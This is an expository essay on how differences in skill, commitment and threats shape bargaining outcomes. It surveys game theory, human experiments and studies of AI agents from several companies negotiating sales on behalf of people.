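Schelling claims in his essay on bargaining that "weakness is often strength", and the board's agent who cannot raise the offer for the house is an example. If the buyer of the machine has bound itself to pay no more than 75 for early delivery, and the seller knows this, the seller can gain 5 or nothing. A seller that is free to adapt and quick to see its own interest will take the 5.

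Weakness helps a party only if it results in a commitment that the other side learns of in time and believes, and that still leaves the other side better off agreeing than refusing. A single commitment within the bargaining range changes each side's share but not the total gain. If the buyer has committed to pay no more than 75 and the seller to accept no less than 125, they can't agree and lose the whole gain of 60. Stronger parties can also commit, and a wealthy firm may find it easier to post a bond that it would forfeit by giving way.

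Game theorists later made the idea precise by modelling the weaker party as a finite automaton, a simple computer program with a limited number of states. The program's current state determines its next move, and the opponent's move then determines which state it enters. This player is weak because its behaviour can depend on only a limited amount of information about earlier moves.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between a player restricted to finite automata, a simple kind of program, and a player with no such limits. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whichever program it faces. It can experiment until it has worked out the program and then respond in the most profitable way. But the weaker player can foresee this and choose a program that makes the stronger player's most profitable response one that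 suits the weaker player. Suppose the weaker player buys a machine from the stronger one every month, using a program that rejects any price above 75. The seller tries higher prices, learns that they never work, and sells at 75 from then on. Gilboa and Samet describe this as "blackmail" and, in their subtitle, as "the tyranny of the weak".

The result requires the automata to be connected, meaning that each can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that this excludes "vengeful" strategies, which may punish an opponent forever for one early move. If these were allowed, no single strategy would be best against every automaton, because a move made to test the opponent could bring permanent punishment.

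The stronger player also needs a great deal of time. Fortnow and Whang studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects in every round. A program with *n* states can defect until its opponent plays one particular sequence of *n* − 1 moves, like the combination of a lock. However the opponent searches, some combination will take at least 2^(*n*−1) rounds to find. For 21 states, that is more than a million.

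The weaker party's advantage comes from being unable to change its program. A player that forgets things but still chooses its best move each time has made no commitment and may lose the advantage. The weaker party also needs something to offer the other side. Gilboa and Samet showed that in a zero-sum game, where no response can benefit both players, the unlimited player can hold the automaton to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

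In most negotiations, one side is more capable but neither has unlimited capability. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, asked how much more complex one player's programs must be before it gains anything in a zero-sum game repeated forever. In Matching Pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The weaker player can choose a random sequence of *n* moves and repeat it. To exploit the repetition, the stronger player's program has to keep track of which sequence it is facing, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with *n*.

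Ben-Porath proved that if the stronger player's programs have, say, *n*³ states and the weaker player's have *n*, the stronger player's advantage shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the stronger player's programs are exponentially larger, that player can identify the weaker player's program and beat it in almost every round. His proof gives the stronger player more than 10²⁴ states to defeat every ten-state program in Matching Pennies. In two-player games that are not zero-sum, a moderate difference in program size likewise has no effect, in the limit, on which payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

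These results depend on both players being able to choose their programs at random. They also concern how complex a strategy each player can carry out, and assume that both players are equally good at choosing a strategy. Ben-Porath's model therefore leaves out the advantage a negotiator gets from being better at working out what to do.

### Extortion in repeated games

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can also take a larger share by making a commitment, while keeping its opponent cooperative. Under the game's standard points, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that, with these points, one player can ensure that the amount by which its long-run average score exceeds 1 is a fixed multiple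 of the amount by which the other player's does, whatever the other player does.

X's strategy depends only on the previous round. For each possible outcome of that round, let *p̃* be the probability that X cooperates next, minus 1 if X has just cooperated. An extortion strategy satisfies

*p̃* = φ[(*S*ₓ − *P*) − χ(*S*ᵧ − *P*)]

where *S*ₓ and *S*ᵧ are the two players' points from that outcome and *P* is the 1 point each gets when both defect. The extortion factor χ is the multiple that X demands, and φ is a small positive number that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the strategy is as follows.

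| Previous round | X's points | Y's points | (*S*ₓ − 1) − 3(*S*ᵧ − 1) | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only Y defected | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only X defected | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Over a long game, the average chance that X cooperates in the next round equals the share of rounds in which X cooperates, because these are the same rounds counted one step apart. The values of *p̃* therefore average to zero, and so do the numbers in the fourth column. This means X's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does.

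Y can raise its own score only by cooperating more, which raises X's score three times as much. If Y always cooperates, X averages about 3.73 points a round and Y about 1.91. Both do better than the 1 point each would get if both always defected. If both always cooperated, each would get 3, so under extortion X gains 0.73, Y loses 1.09 and the total falls by 0.36. X can't raise the factor of three without limit, because Y's best score then falls towards 1 and Y has no reason to cooperate.

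A longer memory does not help Y against an opponent who remembers only the last round. Press and Dyson proved that, whatever long-memory strategy Y uses, some short-memory strategy would get the same results. An ability to learn can even hurt Y. If Y only adjusts its play to raise its own score, X can leave its strategy in place. If Y understands that X might change its strategy, the game becomes an ultimatum game. Y can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both their scores, in the hope that X will demand less.

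### Experiments with extortion

People do often refuse. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what their opponent was. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to finish ahead. Every student would have earned most, on average, by always cooperating.

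The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity. Cooperating 10% less with the harsher extortionate program cost students about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. A failure to learn that cooperation paid probably doesn't explain the students' low cooperation with extortionate programs, because they did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

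The results changed when people knew they were playing a machine and had longer to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested 256 students, varying the length of the game and whether the students knew their opponent was a computer. When students knew this and played 500 rounds, extortion earned an average of 2.94 points a round and generosity earned 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, extortion averaged 3.13, more than constant mutual cooperation would have earned. When students knew but played 60 rounds, extortion only matched generosity, and when they didn't know, it did worse in both lengths of game. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Another possible reason is that there is little point in punishing an opponent that will never change its behaviour.

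*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) reports an experiment with pairs of people in which some players could earn a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partners. Several of these players behaved much like extortioners and did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. They earned less from the game itself than generous players in pairs with no bonus, so extortion paid only because of the €10. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people's attempts at extortion succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, the attempts caused cooperation to break down.

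Extortion was more profitable when one player had more power than the others. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace a partner. The researchers classified 13 of the 29 players with this power as extortioners. These 13 earned an average of 27.1 cents, 5 cents more than the other 16. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents, 6 cents less than they would have earned with a player who did not extort.

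People may also prefer to be represented by an extortioner. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes an experiment in which subgroups elected representatives to play a game where everyone risked a loss if total contributions fell short of a target. Voters favoured representatives who contributed less for their own subgroup and pushed the other subgroups to make up the difference.

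## What experiments show when negotiators differ in ability

A more capable negotiator may increase the total gain, take a larger share of it, or both, and experiments can separate these effects. The total depends on how many worthwhile deals a pair completes and how much of the possible surplus each deal produces.

### Ability among people

Barry and Friedman (1998) found in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* that negotiators with higher cognitive ability reached larger joint gains when there were several issues to settle, but that ability made no difference when the only issue was price. A meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all helped to predict negotiation results, contrary to reviewers' long-held view that individual differences matter little.

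Experience and patience seem to affect each side's share more directly. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which experienced users captured more of the surplus and more patient buyers paid less. They also describe software agents that Green and Plunkett trained on eBay's records in 2022. The agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining longer.

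Comparisons between people are hard to interpret because someone with more experience on eBay may also choose different goods or care more about the money. With AI representatives, researchers can change the negotiating model while keeping the principal, the goods and the instructions the same. The best models are also worth studying for their own sake, since *PieArena* found that they perform at the level of MBA students on business-school negotiation cases.

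### A market with stronger and weaker agents

In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell their belongings (*Project Deal*, Anthropic, 2026). Each employee had a budget of $100. The company's model Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the messaging platform Slack without consulting them again.

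Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the Opus-only markets led to real exchanges, and participants didn't learn which one until they had completed a survey about all four.

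Opus agents got better prices both as sellers and as buyers. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price, $20.05. In one case, an employee's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The $27 difference is a pure transfer from the buyer to the seller, since the bike was worth the same to each of them in both markets.

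These estimates may overstate the effect of bargaining skill. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not assign the deals at random, and it notes that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of a weaker buyer on the price of a given item, so the two kinds of pair were probably trading somewhat different goods.

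The evidence about the total is less clear. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku in the same markets. Some of these extra deals may have been worthwhile trades that Haiku would have missed, which would add to the total, but others may have been trades that Opus agents took from Haiku agents selling something similar. The four markets produced 782 sales, of which 186 were in the Opus-only market with real exchanges, slightly fewer than the average. One market is too few to settle the question, but this result gives no sign that replacing every Haiku agent with Opus would increase trade.

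The number of trades is a crude measure of their value. One agent bought its principal exactly the same snowboard that he already owned. An auction-like sale can raise the surplus as well as the price, because competition among bidders makes it more likely that an item will go to whoever values it most. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several interested parties bid it up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

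People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and scores near either end meant unfair to one side. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents in real markets might not realise they are worse off.

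That conclusion is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. With only 28 people making the comparison, a moderate preference for Opus would be hard to detect. Averages on the fairness scale can also be close to 4 because complaints in opposite directions cancel out. Participants may also have been easy to please because they had volunteered, the sums were small, the other traders were their colleagues, and Anthropic had provided the money.

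### What an agent knows about its principal

The snowboard purchase was a failure of information, and such failures were common in a second experiment. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled market in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and an agent then searched a trading floor for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, which provided a direct measure of how well their agents represented them.

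The agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as the people they represented 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the markets fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about those people. Better haggling could have added little to the total gains, because even a skilled agent can trade for the wrong book if it misjudges what the person it represents wants.

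The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its negotiating results more than its instructions did. The repetition makes this finding firmer than the similar one from Project Deal, where each combination of agents traded only once or twice.

### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), published on 5 December, reported on a Yale study of which of five leading AI models does best when two agents bargain. The article did not name the models or the winner. Its description matches a paper by Bergemann and colleagues, which has five authors, four of them at Yale. Bergemann and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. All five models date from 2025, and the companies have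 since released stronger ones.

Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations over the same 600 products. The seller posted an opening price, and the two sides then took turns for up to ten rounds. Each side knew only its own reservation price. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the products, where the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost. The right result for the other 200 was no deal.

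The design can show whether a seller gains or loses by meeting a more capable buyer. The table covers the 400 products with a possible surplus. Multiplying each model's deal rate by its average share gives the fraction of the potential surplus it captured as a buyer. The rest of the surplus from completed deals went to the sellers it faced.

| Model acting as buyer | Negotiations ending in a deal | Surplus captured by the buyer | Surplus left to the seller |
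|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 46% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 43% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 33% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 32% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 21% | 65% |

The strongest buyer increased the total gains by completing the most deals, but sellers did worse against it than against any other buyer. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3 as the buyer raised the buyer's gain by about 25% of the potential surplus. A little under half of that increase came from sales that would otherwise have failed, and the rest came out of the seller's gain. These figures are approximate because they count every product equally, regardless of its potential surplus.

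Buyers fared even worse against a strong seller. As the seller, o3 reached agreement in 95.6% of cases and took 77% of the surplus in those deals. Its buyers got about 22% of the potential surplus, compared with about 46% when the seller was DeepSeek-V3.

Bergemann and colleagues trace the results to how the models made offers. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close the deal. This let it find out roughly how much each buyer would pay and charge different buyers different prices. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the largest concessions and gave up earliest, so it paid more when it bought and also lost more deals.

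But the prompt had advised every model to open aggressively and slow its concessions, so some of o3's advantage may come from following this advice better. The evidence linking the models' habits to their results also comes from only five models, which differ in many other ways.

Equally able negotiators did not always split the surplus equally. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 divided it almost evenly, but when o3 played itself, the seller got 68%. The seller named the first price, and the advantage this gave seems to have grown with the model's skill.

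The same researchers trained two smaller models, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, to negotiate. Imitating examples from another model roughly doubled the share of the surplus they captured, but they completed fewer deals. Further training through trial and error against GPT-4.1 brought the number of deals back up, but the models lost some of the extra share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. What a developer rewards can therefore determine whether training improves a model's terms or its chance of reaching agreement.

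### Capability and provider

In a negotiation over price alone, the parties can do little to enlarge the surplus except reach agreement. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied contracts that specify both a quantity of goods and a payment. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment determines how the parties divide it. Only the buyer knows how strong demand for the goods is likely to be.

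The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into baseline, mid-tier and flagship models. All three companies have since released stronger models. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party makes its best move given its beliefs about the other and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. The parties in that equilibrium agree after an average of 1.25 rounds.

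The more capable flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible surplus, while baseline models achieved 91.0%. The flagships took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75, apparently because they used rejected proposals to search for better contracts. On these averages, the extra half round would cancel their advantage if each round of delay destroyed more than about 15% of the surplus. The real loss is likely to be far smaller when two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat their discounting of later rounds as a stress test.

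Which company made a model was a better predictor of how the surplus was divided than the model's capability. When the same model played both sides, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The pattern also appeared when models from different companies negotiated with each other. Google's flagship took 67% as a buyer against its rivals' flagships, while Qwen's flagship kept 27% as a seller, the worst result of the three.

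Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic, so its result may not hold between models from different companies. Liang and Xu also found that the more capable model got a larger share when both came from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer received 37.9% of the surplus and a weaker GPT-5-mini buyer received 35.2%. But a principal who chooses a more capable model from a different company may get worse terms. A firm would have to test the specific models in the role they will play, since a model that buys well may sell badly.

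A model's provider is also only a rough guide to how it will bargain. The buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% across the three tiers of Qwen models, a wider gap than the one between the Qwen and OpenAI averages. The study doesn't identify what in the companies' training produces these habits, and a new release could change them. Bergemann and colleagues tested models from three companies and found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and second in both roles. At least in simple price bargaining, a large enough advantage in skill may outweigh a provider's habits.

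Liang and Xu's figures also suggest how much a stronger agent can take before its counterpart would be better off facing a weaker one. Suppose a baseline agent would have secured 91.0% of the possible surplus and split it equally, leaving the counterpart with 45.5%. If a flagship agent in its place raised the total to 98.9%, the counterpart would gain only if the flagship took less than 54% of it, a margin of about 4 percentage points over an equal split. Within a single company's range, swapping the roles of the stronger and weaker models shifted the split by about 17 points. That swap changes the agent on both sides, but even half the shift is about twice the margin. The calculation may overstate this margin, because it assumes that one flagship agent is enough to secure the higher total.

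### Instructions, manner and leverage

Principals can also tell their agents how to negotiate. In Project Deal, some employees asked for friendly negotiation and others told their agents to make low opening offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After accounting for that, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on prices, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The agents could follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a weary cowboy at its principal's request.

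Other instructions had much larger effects. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each would lose with every round of delay. Differences in this stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the surplus. Patience directly influences the terms in Rubinstein's model too, but a principal can choose how patient its AI agent is, so a firm that urgently needs a machine can tell its agent to bargain as if it could wait.

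The 90% figure depends partly on how widely the researchers varied patience compared with the other factors. Both agents took the stated figures as given, whereas in an ordinary negotiation the other side would have to infer how patient an agent was and might not believe its claims. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" affects its manner, while a discount factor changes which offers are worth accepting. This may explain why the first instruction had so little effect and the second so much.

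Skilled prompt writing can make an agent's manner matter more. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on an international competition in which participants designed and refined prompts for negotiating agents. The agents met in more than 180,000 negotiations, which, according to MIT Sloan, ranged from simple sales to contracts with many issues. The competition largely tested the ability of the people who wrote the prompts.

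Warm agents performed better on every main measure, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but reached impasse more often. Warmth therefore seems to help increase both the total value and the agent's own result, while dominance seems to help mainly with the agent's share. These are associations, and participants who made their agents warm may also have written better prompts in other ways.

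*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drawback to aggression. Language models, agents based on Bayesian statistics and 216 people played the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and gained the most, but the other players often refused their offers. By contrast, o3 had combined the most aggressive opening prices with a very high rate of agreement, because it was willing to lower them. An extreme first offer need not prevent a deal if later offers are flexible.

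In most of these experiments, hard bargaining poses little risk to an agent's reputation, because agents that negotiate one sale and then stop cannot lose future business by leaving the other side resentful. People often have to deal with each other again. One participant in Project Deal told the interviewer that he wanted his colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Studies of single deals may therefore understate the value of warmth and overstate the value of getting the last dollar from a buyer.

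Even an able agent can fail to use its principal's bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared human negotiators with four OpenAI models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano) in negotiations over a house. The buyer valued the house at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, so they had $10,000 to divide. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each model, with the same model on both sides, and also tested six situations in which one side had more power.

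*LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adjusted their offers smoothly and tried to infer the other side's position, while the models opened near one end of the bargaining range and aimed for fixed points regardless of leverage or context. If an agent bargained this way, a principal with three other buyers waiting would gain little from having them. The same habit would protect a principal in a weak position, because its agent would not concede more on that account. The models tested were small and inexpensive even for 2025, so the finding may not apply to today's leading models.

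### Agents that accept losses

An agent can agree to terms that leave its principal worse off than no deal would. In Liang and Xu's experiment, baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Avoiding these losses may be the clearest benefit of capability in the study, because it helps principals who would otherwise have lost money on the deal.

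Such deals can destroy value even when one side profits. Suppose the machine costs the seller 60 to supply but is worth only 50 to the buyer. If the seller's agent gives way and accepts 45, the buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 15. The buyer's agent has served its principal, but the buyer and seller together are 10 worse off than with no sale.

Bergemann and colleagues found that a strong opponent could make these mistakes more frequent. Among the 200 products on which no worthwhile deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3, compared with an average of 2.3% across all opponents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 9.5% and 1.9%. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly resisted the pressure. The loss-making deals benefited o3, which itself never sold at a loss and bought at a loss in only 0.1% of cases.

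When a worthwhile deal was possible, each model in the study accepted a loss less than 1% of the time. The models accepted losses mainly when the only correct move was to leave without a deal. The researchers suspect that general-purpose models have difficulty walking away because their training rewards being agreeable.

Consumers can lose in the same way. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research by Zhu and colleagues on AI agents that negotiate retail prices. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. In another case, an agent with a $500 budget agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The agent went $400 over budget, whereas paying 2% more for a phone at that price would add only about $20.

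An agent's principal could prevent many of these losses with an automatic check that compares the terms with the principal's limit before the agent can accept. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. Telling the agent to respect the limit is less reliable. Bergemann and colleagues' prompts prohibited loss-making deals and required each agent to calculate its payoff before accepting an offer, but some agents still accepted losses.

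## Does the weaker party's power to refuse protect it?

An AI representative that checks every offer against its principal's limit will not accept terms that are worse than no deal. A person who understands an offer has much the same protection, since they can turn it down. This suggests a reassuring argument about bargaining between unequals:

1. A deal needs the weaker party's consent.
2. The weaker party consents only to what it prefers to refusing.
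3. Refusing leaves it no worse off than if the stronger party had stayed away.
4. It judges its own interests correctly.

Therefore, the stronger party can gain from a deal only by benefiting the weaker party, or at least by leaving it no worse off.

Let *u* be the weaker party's payoff from the deal, *d* its payoff from refusing, and *b* the payoff it would have had if the stronger party had stayed away. A party that judges correctly accepts only if *u* ≥ *d*, a condition economists call the participation constraint. If refusing is no worse than being left alone, then *d* ≥ *b*, so *u* ≥ *b*. If these premises are true, the conclusion holds however skilled, patient or wealthy the stronger party is.

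### Consent and preference

A deal requires consent, but that requirement doesn't limit what a stronger party does without a deal. A party with enough force may be able to take what it wants. People can also lose from deals in which they have no say, as the machine buyers did when the sellers agreed to fix prices. When a representative negotiates, the representative is the one who consents at the moment of agreement. The Anthropic employees whose agents traded their belongings did not see the offers before their agents accepted them.

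If we infer preferences from choices, then by definition people accept only what they prefer to refusing. But then acceptance doesn't show that a deal is good for the person who accepts it. A father may sign a ruinous loan agreement because the lender will then spare his son's business. Fear can also make people act against their own judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire strong enough to move its victim whether or not the victim thinks it reasonable to comply. Few other philosophers think coercion requires so strong an effect, but when a threat does have that effect, acceptance is poor evidence that the victim thought the deal better than refusing.

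### Threats that make refusal costly

The premise that refusing leaves the weaker party no worse off fails when the stronger party can punish a refusal. In the machine sale with early delivery, neither side gains anything without a deal, and equally skilled negotiators split the surplus of 60 into 30 each, at a price of 100. Suppose the seller can also shut down the buyer's older machines remotely, which would cost the buyer 80 and the seller 4, and threatens to do so unless they reach a deal.

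The no-deal payoffs are now −4 for the seller and −80 for the buyer. A deal worth 60 therefore improves on no deal by 60 + 4 + 80 = 144. If the parties split the improvement equally, each gains 72 over its no-deal payoff. The seller gets −4 + 72 = 68 and the buyer gets −80 + 72 = −8. The buyer pays 138 for a machine that is worth 130 to it.

The deal satisfies the participation constraint because the buyer would rather lose 8 than 80. The buyer has judged its interests correctly and made the best choice available, but it would have been better off never meeting the seller. The threat raised the most the buyer would pay from 130 to 210.

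Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restate Nash's 1953 theory of threats as a game with two stages. Each party first chooses a threat, independently of the other, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then receive the payoffs that Nash's original solution gives for that disagreement point. When they are dividing a sum of money *M* and care about it in proportion to the amount, the seller's payoff is

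(*M* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the seller's and buyer's no-deal payoffs. The seller therefore wants the threat that makes *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible, and the buyer wants one that makes it as small as possible. Every 1 of damage the seller can threaten is worth half a point to it, and every 1 the threat would cost it takes half a point away. Threatening a loss of 80 at a cost of 4 therefore raises the seller's payoff by 38. The buyer ends up with a loss whenever the damage exceeds the seller's cost by more than the surplus of 60.

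A buyer with a threat of its own can recover some of this loss. If it could inflict a loss of 50 on the seller while losing 6 itself, the no-deal payoffs would be −54 for the seller and −86 for the buyer, and the seller would get 46 and the buyer 14 from a deal. In Nash's solution the parties reach a deal without carrying out their threats, so an outsider might see only an amicable sale at an unusual price.

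### When a threat is credible

These calculations assume that the seller would carry out its threat. But once the buyer has refused, shutting down the machines would cost the seller 4 and gain it nothing. A buyer that expects the seller to see this can ignore the threat and negotiate as before. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) found that the results change when the parties cannot commit to their threats, and that recovering the original results takes additional assumptions. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) cite an earlier proof by Shavell and Spier that a threat extracts nothing if carrying it out would hurt the party making it and the parties cannot bind themselves, even if they keep dealing with each other forever.

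One way around this is for the seller to bind itself in advance, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. Schwarz and Sonin found another, which they call brinkmanship. The aggressor takes a visible step that only risks causing the mutual damage. Suppose a shutdown would cost the buyer 80 and the seller 4 every year from then on, and the seller can take a step with a 10% chance of causing one. If the buyer stops paying, the seller can accept this and receive nothing in future, or it can take the step, with a 10% chance of losing 4 a year and a 90% chance that the payments resume. The step is worthwhile if the payments exceed about 0.44 a year, because 0.9 × 0.44 is about 0.1 × 4. The seller can repeat the step for as long as the buyer holds out, so the buyer may end up paying almost 80 a year.

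A full shutdown does not have this effect because it leaves the seller no future payments to protect. Brinkmanship works only if both sides expect that one unpunished refusal would end the payments for good. In some of the model's other equilibria, the aggressor regularly takes the dangerous step and the damage sometimes occurs.

Schwarz and Sonin illustrate the idea with Eon de Beaumont, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He threatened to reveal them unless the king gave him money and let him stay in England. Publishing everything would have made him despised in both countries, so the threat seemed empty. After he published a pamphlet of small extracts and hints, France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

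The victim also needs a reason to think paying will help. Nash assumed agreements were enforceable. Without enforcement, the seller could take its 138 and make the same threat next month. Schwarz and Sonin show that a steady stream of payments can prevent an attack when a single payment would not, because an aggressor that attacks loses the remaining payments.

Reputation can also make threats credible. Abreu and Pearce studied long relationships in which there is a small chance that either party is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed plan regardless of the consequences. Ordinary negotiators then gain by imitating stubborn ones, and the side that loses more by waiting tends to give way. Suppose the surplus of 60 is available every year, and the seller can inflict its damage in every year without a deal. The seller insists on 68, which leaves the buyer −8, and the buyer insists on losing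 nothing, which would give the seller 60, so they disagree over 8 a year. Compared with giving in, each year of waiting costs the buyer 72, because it loses 80 instead of 8, and costs the seller 64. The buyer loses more by waiting, so it is more likely to give in at the start. Abreu and Pearce proved that, as the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, the parties' payoffs approach those in Nash's theory of threats. Their result requires that the parties can sign enforceable contracts once they agree.

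The law can make a threat worthless even when the seller is willing to carry it out. Suppose a court would make the seller pay the buyer 80 in compensation for a shutdown. The no-deal payoffs would then be −84 for the seller and 0 for the buyer. By Nash's formula, the seller would get −12 if it made the threat, compared with 30 if it didn't.

### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

"Pay 138 or I'll shut down your machines" and "pay 125 or you get no machine" have the same form. In each, the seller states what it will do if the buyer pays and if the buyer doesn't. Philosophers usually call the first a threat and the second an offer, and most hold that only threats coerce.

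Much of this work starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In simplified form, Nozick held that one person coerces another by credibly announcing a consequence that makes an action less attractive than not doing it, when the other person refrains partly to avoid that consequence. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, and an offer if it is not. The first proposal is a threat because a shutdown is worse than the buyer's normal situation. The second is an offer because having no new machine is normal for the buyer.

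Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave performs an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses gets only the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating him at all.

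Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal to the slave a threat. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of his cases, in which a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says that the addict must now also perform a disagreeable task. The addict prefers what usually happens to what morality requires, so by Nozick's rule this is also a threat. But if preferences settled every case, as the philosopher Michael Gorr proposed, many ordinary business proposals would be threats. For example, customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company would be threatening them when it said it would cut them off for not paying.

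Alan Wertheimer defended a moral baseline in his 1987 book *Coercion*. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer will make the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right. It coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Zimmerman had already argued against Nozick's use of a moral baseline. People cite coercion to explain why an arrangement is wrong, he argued, and they cannot do that if they must first decide what is wrong in order to identify coercion. He thought coercion was wrong because it undermines freedom, and that an account of coercion should refer to freedom directly.

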